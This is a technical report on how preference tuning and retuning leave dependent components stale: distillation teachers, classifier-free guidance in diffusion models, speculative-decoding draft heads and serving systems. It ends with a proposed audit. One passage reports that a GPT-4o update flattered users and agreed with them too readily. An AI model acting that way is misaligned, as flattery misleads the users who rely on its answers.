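Tuning often makes a teacher more useful. In the clearest case, another experiment by Cui and colleagues, the teacher and student began as the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and differed only in that the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, had then been trained with reinforcement learning. Without that training, the two models would have agreed on every token and the student would have had nothing to learn. Learning from the tuned teacher raised the student's accuracy on AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%.

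The teacher and student's shared origin probably helped, because the student could already write the kind of answer that the teacher scored highly. Distillation made the student more reliable but didn't enable it to solve new problems. Given up to 1,024 tries per problem, the original student solved every problem that the distilled one could. This suggests that on-policy distillation works best when the student already succeeds occasionally. If the student almost never produces a behaviour, such as a particular kind of refusal, it may first need training on written examples.

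The distillation method can matter as much as the teacher. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways and then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48 | 51.90 |
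| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 37.75 | 47.48 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 |

The same teacher helped when used for on-policy distillation and hurt when used for SFT. SFT made the student much more certain of its next word at key points in its reasoning, with entropy falling from 0.97 to 0.24, while on-policy distillation left entropy at 1.05. Dong and colleagues suggest that the remaining uncertainty gave reinforcement learning more alternatives to work with. SFT would have looked better if the students had been tested straight after distillation, so even testing the student can be misleading if more training is to follow.

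The experiment does not show that the teacher's reinforcement learning helped, because it did not include a version of the teacher from before that training, and the teacher was four times the student's size. The same comparison is missing for ordinary preference tuning and safety training. Researchers could make it by distilling the pre-tuning and post-tuning versions of a teacher into identical students, using the same prompts, and measuring the students' accuracy and refusals.

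## Why can preference tuning weaken guidance in image generators?

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) steers an image using the difference between two predictions, a conditional one made with the prompt and an unconditional one made without it. The same network usually makes both predictions, so preference tuning changes the weights behind both, but it usually does nothing to control the difference between them.

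Most generators that use CFG are diffusion models. In training, the software adds a known amount of random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the software removes part of the predicted noise at each step, often over 50 steps.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to make both predictions by removing the prompt or label from a random share of the training examples. When generating, the software combines the predictions:

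guided = conditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The number w sets the guidance strength. By Bayes' rule, an image fits a prompt well if it is much more probable with the prompt than without it. The difference between the predictions points roughly towards such images, so a larger w gives images that match the prompt more clearly but vary less. Many papers use a guidance scale equal to w + 1, so a scale of 7 means w = 6.

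### How guidance magnifies a mismatch

A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the problem. With w = 6, a conditional prediction of 1.0 and an unconditional one of 0.4, the guided prediction is 1.0 + 6 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 4.6.

Suppose preference tuning raises both predictions by 0.5. The difference is still 0.6 and the result is 5.1, so the tuning affects the result by the same 0.5. If the unconditional prediction rises by only 0.3, the difference grows to 0.8 and the result is 6.3. If it rises by 0.7, the difference shrinks to 0.4 and the result is 3.9, which is lower than before tuning even though both predictions went up. In general,

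change in result = change in conditional + w × (change in conditional − change in unconditional).

An unconditional prediction that lags behind makes guidance exaggerate the tuning, and one that moves too far makes guidance cancel it.

Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for these models, does not directly control which of these happens. A diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of a whole image, so the method uses errors in predicting noise instead. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, set out its loss. For two images made from the same prompt, with noise added to both, it is

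loss = −ln σ(k × (improvement on preferred image − improvement on rejected image)),

where k is a positive number and "improvement" means the reference model's error minus the trained model's error. Every prediction in this formula uses the prompt. Unless the software also drops some prompts during tuning, the unconditional prediction changes only because it shares the same weights.

### A test that needs no new training

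Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion-NPO* that preference tuning neglects the unconditional prediction. Guidance pushes the image away from that prediction, so they want it to represent images people dislike, but tuning the whole network moves the prediction towards images people like. The problem they describe is the opposite of staleness, since they think the unconditional prediction would work better if it were partly out of date.

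Researchers compared two ways of generating images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image generator, after tuning it with direct preference optimization (DPO). Both used the same random seeds. The first used the tuned model for both the conditional and unconditional predictions. The second used the tuned model only for the conditional prediction and a merged model, with weights that were 60% tuned and 40% original, for the unconditional one. Images from the second method more often received the higher automatic preference score.

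If predictions change in proportion to the weights, as they roughly do for small changes, the merge corresponds to the case above in which the unconditional prediction rises by 0.3 instead of 0.5. The table also includes the case where that prediction comes from the original model.

| Source of the unconditional prediction | Unconditional prediction | Guided result | Change from 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
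| Tuned model | 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| 60/40 merge | 0.7 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Original model | 0.4 | 8.1 | 3.5 |

The merge makes the effect of tuning 3.4 times as large, and the original model makes it 7 times as large, which may be too much. When Wang and colleagues used the original model for the unconditional prediction on Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 fell from 27.19 to 26.96 and ImageReward fell from 0.27 to 0.13, while PickScore rose from 21.12 to 21.26. The same arrangement produced blurry images on the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). *Steering Guidance for Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also used the difference between the original and DPO-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It reports a better PickScore than ordinary CFG, and PickScore was also the only preference score that rose for Wang and colleagues.

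The merge test therefore shows that guidance can amplify a preference when the unconditional prediction shifts slightly less than the conditional one, but not that DPO damaged guidance by the prompt. If DPO moves both predictions equally, as in the first row, guidance by the prompt is as strong as before. Wang and colleagues do not report how far DPO moved each prediction, but anyone with both sets of weights could measure this by running both models on the same noisy images.

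### Training a negative model

The full method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains a model for the unconditional prediction. It runs ordinary preference tuning with the labels reversed, so the model learns to produce the images people rejected. Using this model alone makes the two predictions too different, so the software adds the model's weight changes to some or all of those from the ordinary tuning. Higher is better for both automatic scores in the table.

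| Model | HPSv2 | HPSv2 with NPO | PickScore | PickScore with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 26.84 | 27.36 | 20.75 | 21.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 after DPO | 25.05 | 27.60 | 20.98 | 21.58 |
| SDXL | 27.89 | 28.11 | 22.06 | 22.32 |
| SDXL after DPO | 28.58 | 28.78 | 22.57 | 22.69 |

On these figures, DPO lowered the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 1.8 points, to 25.05, and NPO then raised it above the original score. The drop is probably not real. The paper's appendix gives the DPO-tuned model 27.17 and 27.19 in two comparisons, both slightly above the original model. In separate tests by Jiang and colleagues, the DPO-tuned model beat the original on HPSv2 for 68% of prompts. The 25.05 is close to the scores that Wang and colleagues copied from another paper for two other tuning methods, so a different test set-up may explain the low score.

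NPO raises the DPO-tuned model's score by 0.41 points, from 27.19, and the untuned model's by 0.52. On SDXL, the gains are 0.20 for the tuned model and 0.22 for the untuned one. NPO should help tuned models more than untuned ones if preference tuning had broken guidance. A more likely explanation is that the ordinary unconditional prediction doesn't represent what people dislike, with or without tuning.

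The merge test is better evidence about the cause than these scores. It uses only existing weights and changes only how far the unconditional prediction has moved. NPO adds a second network and another round of preference training, either of which could improve the images. Wang and colleagues tested whether longer training would work as well by running DPO for ten times as many steps. Its scores never exceeded 27.37 on HPSv2 or 21.19 on PickScore, while ordinary DPO plus NPO reached 27.46 and 21.47. Longer training is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the reversed labels may still have taught the second model something that the first round did not.

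### Are the images better, or only the scores?

HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore are models trained on people's choices between images. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that HPSv2 and ImageReward give higher scores to strongly guided images even when the guidance makes them worse. For one SDXL prompt, an astronaut riding a horse, raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 increased the HPSv2 score from 31.45 to 32.60 while the picture began to deteriorate. Most of the gains from NPO in the table are smaller than that increase.

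This matters because a lagging unconditional prediction can have the same effect as a larger w. In the example, the merge gave 6.3, and the tuned model alone would give the same result at w = 8, since 1.5 + 8 × 0.6 = 6.3. In a real image, the two changes can point in different directions, so they may not be equivalent.

*Guidance Matters* separates them by splitting each method's effect into a part that points the same way as ordinary guidance and a part at right angles to it. The first part gives an equivalent guidance scale for ordinary CFG, and the paper compares the method with CFG at that scale. On one set of prompts, only three of eight methods still won more than half of the comparisons, averaged over five scores. The paper's own method, built to exploit the bias, had an HPSv2 win rate of 62% against CFG at the usual scale but 48% at the matched scale.

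NPO was not one of the eight, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their merge with stronger CFG. PickScore did not keep rising with guidance strength in the SDXL test, so NPO's gains on it are harder to dismiss. But PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which also supplied Wang and colleagues' test prompts.

In their study with human judges, fifteen volunteers cast 750 votes and favoured NPO most clearly for fine detail and for colour and lighting. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and a customised model called DreamShaper, so the study did not test whether NPO helps after DPO.

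In an outside check using automatic scores, Jiang and colleagues found that adding NPO to DPO-tuned SDXL raised its average win rate against the original SDXL from 66.3% to 70.4% across six scores. But its win rate on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches the text, fell from 61.6% to 57.8%, and also fell on two other sets of prompts. This would make sense if guidance now pushed images partly towards a preferred look instead of the prompt.

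### When fine-tuning damages the unconditional prediction

The evidence of real damage is stronger for models that developers have fine-tuned to accept a new kind of input. Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, studied several of these, including Zero-1-to-3, which takes a photograph and a camera position and draws the object from the new angle, and Versatile Diffusion, which makes variations of a given image. This fine-tuning typically removes the condition in only 5% to 20% of examples, so the model gets little training in unconditional prediction.

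The researchers first generated images with no condition. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an Inception Score of 14.1, where higher is better. Two fine-tuned models descended from it, Zero-1-to-3 and Versatile Diffusion, scored 9.1 and 2.7. The researchers then kept each fine-tuned model's conditional prediction but took the unconditional prediction from its base model. The table shows how this changed conditional images for these models and for three versions of another model, DiT, that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. LPIPS measures how much an image differs visually from the correct picture, and FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Lower is better for both.

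| Model and measure | Own unconditional prediction | Base model's unconditional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-1-to-3, LPIPS | 0.182 | 0.163 |
| Versatile Diffusion, FID | 8.38 | 6.68 |
| DiT tuned on scenes (SUN397), FID | 17.12 | 14.51 |
| DiT tuned on food (Food101), FID | 18.31 | 17.67 |
| DiT tuned on objects (Caltech101), FID | 24.05 | 24.15 |

The last dataset was less than a tenth the size of the other two, and Phunyaphibarn and colleagues suggest that the model had time to learn it properly. Both measures compare the output with real or correct images, so these results avoid the main weakness of the preference scores. The improvements for Zero-1-to-3 and Versatile Diffusion also held at every guidance scale the researchers tried.

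The replacement unconditional predictions did not have to come from the base model it was fine-tuned from. For Zero-1-to-3, Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked better than version 1.4, with an LPIPS of 0.158. For Versatile Diffusion, the best FID, 6.29, came from using PixArt-α, which has a different architecture. The problem was therefore the fine-tuned model's poor unconditional predictions, and good ones from another model could fix it.

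These experiments tested added conditions, and the repair does not carry over directly to preference tuning. Using the original model's unconditional prediction lowered two of the preference scores for the DPO-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. This may be because DPO adds no new condition and probably damages the unconditional prediction less, so the swap has less to repair and mainly exaggerates the preference. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues likewise found smaller gains for models that attach an adapter to the network, which leaves the unconditional prediction closer to the original.

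More training on the new data may not help either. In *Domain Guidance* (2025), a study of domain fine-tuning, researchers trained a separate unconditional model to guide the fine-tuned one, and the images got worse the longer they trained the separate model.

### Using the preference model as guidance

Jiang and colleagues use the gap between the original and tuned models deliberately. Their method, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), treats the original model as the unconditional prediction and the preference-tuned model as the conditional one:

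guided = original + w × (tuned − original)

This resembles proxy tuning, which steers language models with a small model's logits. Both models receive the prompt, and ordinary CFG remains on. DPO overfits when it runs for long, so the method tunes the model lightly and uses guidance to amplify the result. The learning rate, adjusted for batch size, was about a twentieth of the one in the original Diffusion-DPO work. A variant called contrastive PGD trains one model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, then adds the difference between their predictions to the original model's prediction.

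The table shows the results on SDXL. The first column gives the win rate against the original SDXL, averaged over six automatic scores. The second comes from 20 people who picked one to three images out of six for each of 55 prompts.

| Method | Automatic win rate | How often people picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 50.0% | 18.9% |
| NPO without DPO | 55.0% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 66.3% | 29.5% |
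| PGD | 69.4% | 45.5% |
| Contrastive PGD | 70.5% | 33.0% |
| PGD merged into one model | 76.9% | not tested |

PGD led by a much wider margin in human preferences than in the automatic scores. Jiang and colleagues caution that people may pick the most distinctive image when several are acceptable, which would favour PGD.

The merged version in the last row runs no second model for preference guidance. Instead, it moves the original weights six times as far as the light tuning did. Six was the best of several multiples tried, which may inflate its score. But since the merged version beat PGD, the gain seems to come from a stronger preference shift rather than from running two models.

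As with proxy tuning, leaving PGD on after tuning the main model would apply the same preferences twice. Jiang and colleagues did this deliberately with the DPO-tuned SDXL, and its average win rate rose from 66.3% to 75.0%. The scores show no harm, but several of them also tend to be higher when guidance is too strong.

### Tuning with guidance on, or doing without it

Diffusion-DPO trains on unguided predictions, but users see guided images. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the images it trains on and can do so with or without guidance.

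*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) found problems with reinforcement learning both with and without guidance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium depends heavily on guidance. Without it, the model's score on GenEval, which tests whether images show the requested objects correctly, fell from 0.63 to 0.24. Reinforcement learning without guidance earned high rewards, but the images tended to lose the background and setting. With guidance, one family of training methods stalled and produced blurry or illegible lettering. The paper attributes this to a lasting mismatch between the guided model that generated images for training and the model being trained. Its method tracks the guided model's behaviour to correct for this mismatch.

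Other groups leave guidance out. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) argues that CFG already works like a simple form of reinforcement, with the conditional prediction as the good example and the unconditional one as the bad, so training can produce the same effect. In *UDM-GRPO* (2026), removing guidance from reinforcement learning made the images worse at first, but with more training they became better than those from methods that kept it. *SCALE* (2026) also trains models to work without guidance. Its blind study with 20 people compared it with another guidance-free method, so the votes don't show whether it matches a model that uses CFG.

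A model that needs no guidance doesn't use an unconditional prediction, so errors in that prediction can't affect its images. It also makes one prediction per step instead of two. But developers have to retrain the main model so that it works without guidance. The table compares this approach with the other options.

| Option | Extra training | Cost when generating |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 merge | None | A second set of weights in memory |
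| NPO | A second round of preference tuning | A second set of weights, or a small add-on |
| Base model's unconditional prediction | None | For Zero-1-to-3, memory rises from 4.9 to 10.1 GB and time from 2.9 to 3.6 seconds per image |
| PGD | Light preference tuning | About twice the time |
| Contrastive PGD | Two light tuning runs | About three times the time |
| PGD merged into one model | Light preference tuning | No extra cost |
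| Guidance-free model | Retraining the main model | About half the predictions |

Some of the extra data collection and computation can be avoided. *Self-NPO* (2025) trains the negative model without preference labels. Using contrastive PGD for all 50 steps won 79.1% of PickScore comparisons but took three times the usual generation time. Using it for only the first 10 steps won 70.2% and took 1.4 times the usual time.

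None of these studies tested safety training. If safety training taught an image generator to avoid certain content, guidance could amplify that change or cancel it, depending on how much the training also changed the unconditional prediction. Testing the generator with guidance switched off would miss both effects.

The merge is the easiest option to try for a team that has just preference-tuned a generator, since it needs only the old weights. The team should first try several values of w with the tuned model alone and have people judge the images. If a different w works as well as the merge, the team doesn't need to keep a second set of weights in memory.

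## What do laboratories and model providers check now?

Before a release, developers mostly test the quality of the model's answers, and they publish much less about the rest of the system that delivers them. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, is a useful case because it covers both the tests and the serving software. For the main benchmarks, it lists settings such as the sampling temperature, maximum answer length and context limit, but not the number format or whether speculative decoding was on.

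The number format matters because GLM-5 exists in more than one, and a reader can't tell which version produced the published scores. The developers prepared the model for 4-bit weights during SFT, generated practice answers for reinforcement learning in an 8-bit format, and compressed parts of the model to 4 bits for Huawei's chips. The table lists what the developers disclose about each part of the system.

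| Part of the system | What the developers disclose |
|---|---|
| Main model | Scores on dozens of tests, with sampling settings for many |
| Draft head | An acceptance length of 2.76 on private prompts, without the training stage at which they measured it |
| Compressed version for Huawei chips | A statement that it loses no significant accuracy, without scores |
| Indexer, which selects the earlier text the model attends to | That they froze it during reinforcement learning, without a comparison against updating it |
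| Outside companies that serve the model | The names of 21, without a comparison of their output |

The indexer depends on the model. The developers fitted it to the model, then froze it while reinforcement learning changed the model. They did this to speed up training and keep it stable. The finished model scores well on long documents, so any mismatch between the indexer and the model can't have been disastrous, but the developers don't say whether a refitted indexer would do better.

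The developers ran some tests that come closer to what users experience. They built 650 test cases from failures that users had reported in production, 450 on following instructions and 200 on calling tools. Before announcing the model, they also released it anonymously as Pony Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. This let real users try a served version, but the developers describe only its popularity and people's guesses about who had made it, not its speed or error rate. None of the published evaluations measures refusals of harmful requests, though the developers may have run such tests privately.

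### How developers maintain draft heads

Many current models come with a built-in draft model, the multi-token prediction head. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them. During reinforcement learning, developers have to decide whether to keep training this head.

Training a multi-token prediction head together with the main model can damage the main model. The head reads the main model's internal state, so correcting the head's bad guesses can also change the main model's weights. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on MiMo-7B-RL in *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration*. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 58.9% when they blocked the head's corrections from reaching the main model and 47.7% when they allowed them through.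 On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy was 45.3% with blocking and 16.1% without. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning favours high-reward answers, while the head's ordinary loss treats good and bad answers alike.

Blocking the flow is called detaching the head. Unlike a frozen head, a detached head can still learn. Wang and colleagues write that it can adapt only through separate training afterwards, but He and colleagues trained a detached head from random weights, and it learned throughout the run. Training can also be safe without detaching the head. When Wang and colleagues gave the head the same reward-based objective as the main model and kept adjusting its influence, average accuracy rose to 61.7%.

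They also report that the developers of GLM-5 and of Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, detached the head during reinforcement learning, and that NVIDIA refitted the head of Nemotron 3 Super afterwards. They say the developers of DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Qwen3-Next and StepFun-3.5-Flash have not reported what they did with theirs.

GLM-5's developers do not confirm the claim about their model. *GLM-5* reports that they used the head to speed up reinforcement learning, particularly for the slowest answers, but does not say whether they detached, froze or updated it. The claim is plausible, because the documentation for slime, their training software, describes a way to update the head during reinforcement learning. LMSYS (2025), the group behind the serving program SGLang, reports that generation was at least 25% faster with online training of the head than with a frozen head, and that the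 benefit was largest late in training.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the earlier training stages. Cursor trained new draft layers to reproduce the main model's probabilities, starting from a checkpoint taken midway through additional pre-training. It then trained the layers and the model together during context extension and supervised fine-tuning. Joint training is probably less risky at those stages than in reinforcement learning, because the model and the draft layers both learn to predict the same text.

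NVIDIA's practice is easier to confirm. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it describes a final phase called MTP Boosting:

1. Engineers froze the main model after its last round of distillation.
2. The finished model answered a mix of general and agent-style prompts at temperature 1.
3. The head trained on these answers for 12,000 steps, learning to match the main model's full probabilities instead of only the chosen tokens.

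At the stated batch size and length limit, this is at most about 6 billion tokens. The table shows acceptance lengths when the head proposes seven tokens at a time.

| Type of request | Temperature 0, before | Temperature 0, after | Temperature 1, before | Temperature 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5.15 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 4.87 |
| Role-play | 2.80 | 2.94 | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Average of 11 types | 4.39 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 4.33 |

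The average gain is 4% to 5%, but it doesn't measure staleness. NVIDIA had already trained the head at every earlier stage, and says it added the extra phase because the head's inputs differ between training and use. In ordinary training, each further prediction reads only the internal states that the head produced one step earlier, while in use it reads a mixture of the main model's states and the head's own. The gain was largest for the tokens furthest ahead, as expected if this explanation is right. The same procedure would also repair a stale head, but NVIDIA's comparison begins after all the tuning, so it doesn't measure how much the tuning had reduced acceptance.

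NVIDIA also reports speed gains of 3.15% for summarisation and 5.82% for coding. These are exactly the ratios of the acceptance lengths, so NVIDIA seems to have calculated the gains rather than timed them. The 11 types of request don't include one for requests that the model should refuse. A head that predicted refusals badly would therefore barely affect these averages, even though NVIDIA's training included RLHF and a teacher that resists malicious instructions hidden in documents.

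NVIDIA now routinely refits draft heads on the finished model. *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (2026) gives the training schedules for four Nemotron models. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, engineers trained the head for 4,000 steps on an SFT checkpoint, then for another 25,000 on the final model. For the older Nemotron 3 Super, they further trained the head NVIDIA had already released and issued a second version. A draft head can therefore be improved after release without changing the model it serves.

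A head can start as a copy of another model's head. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the head for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning began as the one from Nemotron 3 Super Base. NVIDIA then froze the main model and trained the head on 100 billion tokens, far more than the later refits used.

Other teams could easily skip this work. The *Guide to Using MTP in SFT/RL Training and Inference* for verl, another reinforcement learning framework, describes a setting that loads the head without training it and exports it with the tuned model. According to the guide, the result "can be directly used for online deployment". The files will load and run, but the head still matches the model from before reinforcement learning.

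Training a separate draft model takes more resources. He et al. estimate that training an EAGLE-style draft for a 70-billion-parameter target takes roughly 5,000 GPU hours. A laboratory that updates its model every few weeks therefore has a reason to keep the old draft as long as its speed is tolerable.

### What went wrong despite testing

NVIDIA reports that, before release, its engineers caught a cross-component failure caused by tuning. They had developed the student and the specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra in parallel, and many of the teachers had their own SFT data. Distilling those teachers directly into the student gave disappointing results. The engineers then gave the student a short round of SFT on data like the teacher's before distillation. The table compares the two approaches on office tasks (GDPval), difficult web searches (BrowseComp) and expert-level questions (Humanity's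 Last Exam).

| Test | Student before | Distillation alone | Short SFT, then distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

According to NVIDIA, the teachers' scores were unreliable because they were scoring answers unlike their own. The short SFT may also have taught the student some of the missing skills directly. NVIDIA describes the SFT for office tasks as a way to pass on a stronger model's working habits, but it gives no score for the student after SFT alone. The teachers' results were good, so engineers could see the problem only by testing the student. The tuning here was specialist SFT and reinforcement learning, not safety training.

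GLM-5's developers found a mismatch between the program that trained the model and the program that generated its practice answers. For each new token, the model's indexer selects 2,048 earlier positions to read. Fast versions of this selection step could give slightly different results from one run to the next, so the two programs sometimes selected different positions. Reinforcement learning exposed this fault but did not cause it. Performance fell drastically after only a few steps, and entropy dropped sharply. The developers fixed the problem with a slower selection step that always gives the same result.

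The best-known failure of release testing had a different cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that its offline tests and its trials with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. Preference tuning did cause this failure. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

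The fault lay in the tuned model itself, not in a stale component. The incident is closer to the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described, because changes that had each looked beneficial did harm together. The incident also shows that even a trial on the live system can miss a problem if nobody measures the quality that has changed.

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes the opposite case, in which sound models ran on a faulty serving system. Three faults overlapped in August and early September. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. A compiler fault could make the software drop the most likely token when choosing the next one.

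Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on its production systems. These faults show that testing a model before release is a poor check on the servers that will run it, though they are not examples of staleness, because retuning caused none of them.

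The incident closest to a failing draft model comes from a single practitioner, Verma, who ran an EAGLE-3 draft head with a Qwen3 model. The Qwen3 model accepted about 0.283 of the tokens the head proposed. On a later version of SGLang, it accepted about 0.0005, and the software gave no error. The model and head were the same in both runs, with no tuning in between.

Verma calls this a reproducibility warning and not "a clean patch-only ablation", because the launch settings of the first run were lost. That caution is right, since nobody can rule out that a setting changed between the runs. A table caption in the same chapter nevertheless says that only a dependency had changed.

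Ordinary staleness is unlikely to explain a number this low. If the head proposed three tokens at a time, the target would accept about one token in every 670 checks. The target still accepted about one in six from the outdated draft for Qwen2.5-Math, the worst case Lin and colleagues measured on school mathematics. A more likely explanation is that the head loaded wrongly or received the wrong internal states. With exact checking, the model would still pass a test of answer quality. Verma now recommends recording the exact software version and launch command with every result, and measuring again after any version change.

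### Outside providers and rules on retesting

A developer that releases a model's weights doesn't control how other companies serve it. Each of the 21 providers that GLM-5's developers name can choose its own number format, chat template and draft model. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, publishes a test that sends the same requests to outside providers and to Moonshot's own service, then checks whether the model calls tools at the same points and formats the calls correctly. The test can catch a broken template or careless compression. Neither this test nor TAIS, Kadadekar's screen for unsafe changes, would catch a stale draft model under exact checking, because both compare only the answers.

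Providers have a commercial reason to watch speed. Baseten, one of the companies that serve GLM-5, says that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on a model often lowers its draft's acceptance rate unless the draft is retrained too. Baseten's *Live draft model training for speculative decoding* describes a system that retrains the draft continuously. It takes the target's internal states from live requests and trains the draft on them immediately, so they don't have to be stored. For Kimi K2, a single training example can exceed 2 gigabytes, and a full training run needs millions of examples.

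Baseten, which sells the service, reports that the median acceptance rate rose by 20% where it introduced this system. That figure combines two effects, because the draft model adapts both to changes in the target model and to what each customer's users ask. Continuous training should still help after a safety update, because the draft model would start learning the new refusals as soon as users triggered them, though it would learn slowly if few users did.

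The law rarely goes into this much detail, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The rule covers the whole system, not just the model inside it. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and robustness.

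Retuning a model without updating the value function that steers its answers could meet that definition if accuracy fell. A slower draft model probably would not. Most general chatbots are also not high-risk systems under the Act. The duty to reassess has no effect until someone notices the drop in accuracy, so the rule depends on the provider already testing the whole system after each update.

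## What would an audit have to measure to catch these failures?

Staleness is a fault in a pair of components, so testing the retuned model alone can't reveal it. An audit has to work through the dependencies one at a time:

1. List every component and the model or models that developers fitted it to.
2. Record the exact version of each one, along with the serving software, chat template and settings.
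3. Decide in advance which changes trigger a retest.
4. When one of those changes happens, test every dependency that it affects.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a complete audit of this kind. Some of the tests below are established practice, and others are inferred from how the dependencies work.

The list should include stored numbers as well as models. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recommends computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by about half. The stored file needs a label naming the model that produced it. If a component depends on several others, as PPO's value network does, the list should name them all.

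The version record should come from the running system, not the script that launched it. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) compared ways of training a model by reinforcement learning on answers from an outdated copy of itself. A launch script overwrote one setting by mistake, so three runs that should have used different data orders all used the same one, and the run labels did not show the error.

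Another of Pan's mistakes shows how a log can look normal while training goes wrong. PPO has a safeguard called clipping, which should limit updates when the model has moved far from the outdated copy that wrote the answers. The model had drifted 7 to 9 nats per token from that copy, but the log showed that clipping never acted, because the software was comparing the model with itself. Accuracy on school mathematics ended between 10% and 28%, compared with 76% to 79% for a different correction that used the outdated copy's own probabilities. Pan advises logging the quantity that defines the comparison. For an audit, that means recording a checksum of the weights that each component was fitted to, because a file name can stay the same when the weights change.

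The pipeline should be retested after any change to the chat template, system prompt, number format or version of the serving software, as well as after a change to the weights, since each can change the probabilities that a component relies on.

### A cheap test for each dependency

| Component | Test | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Loss at the first training step, normally 0.693 | A correctly loaded reference that ranks answers badly | Established for the average loss, an inference for single pairs |
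| Draft model | Acceptance length for each type of request | A slowdown that appears only on a busy server | Established, but refusals are an inferred addition |
| Reward model | Predicted preferences against people's choices between the new model's answers | Flaws that the people choosing also overlook | Established for new reward models, an inference after retuning |
| Value function | Stored values against fresh completions | Errors on partial answers unlike those in the sample | Used in research, an inference as a release test |
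| Teacher | Short trial distillations from the old and new versions | Effects that appear only after longer or further training | Inference |
| Unconditional prediction | Images at several guidance strengths, judged by people | Changes that no guidance strength can imitate | Sweeps are common, but this use is an inference |

The reference test takes almost no extra work, because Hugging Face's trainer logs the loss and the average reward margin by default. A tutorial by walkinglabs gives about 0.693 as the normal starting loss, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a stale reference among the common mistakes in DPO. The trainer averages the logged loss over several steps unless engineers set the logging interval to one. The test also passes if someone loads the same wrong checkpoint as both the policy and the reference, so it doesn't replace the version record.

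vLLM already counts the tokens that a draft model proposes and the number accepted. Kadadekar read these counters before and after each request, which gives an acceptance rate for each type of prompt. Because the counters are running totals, a tester has to send each type of prompt separately. The prompts should include some that the new model refuses.

A tester can check a value function by having the retuned model finish 200 partial answers 16 times each. These 3,200 completions would estimate the average success rate on those partial answers to within about 2 percentage points. The tester should also compare alternative openings to the same answer, since a value function can be right on average and still rank them in the wrong order. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for a similar check on reward models. The code groups pairs of answers by how strongly the reward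 model favours one of them, then compares the predicted probability in each group with the observed result. After retuning, the check requires new human choices between the retuned model's answers.

The trial distillation is the weakest of the low-compute tests. In Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment, the brief teacher lowered its student's score by about 2 points. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes roughly 9,500 answers from each student if the two students answer different questions. A short trial would catch a collapse like the one Cui and colleagues saw, but probably not a loss this small.

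For image generators, an audit should run the old and tuned versions on the same prompts and random seeds at each guidance strength. People should judge the results, since automatic scores can reward excessive guidance. If the tuned model's images look best at a different strength from the old one's, changing that setting may be enough to fix the problem.

### Swapping old and new

A failed test doesn't always mean that a component is stale, because the new model may simply be worse. A two-by-two swap can distinguish these cases. The tester runs the old and new models, each with the old component and with a refitted one, and calculates

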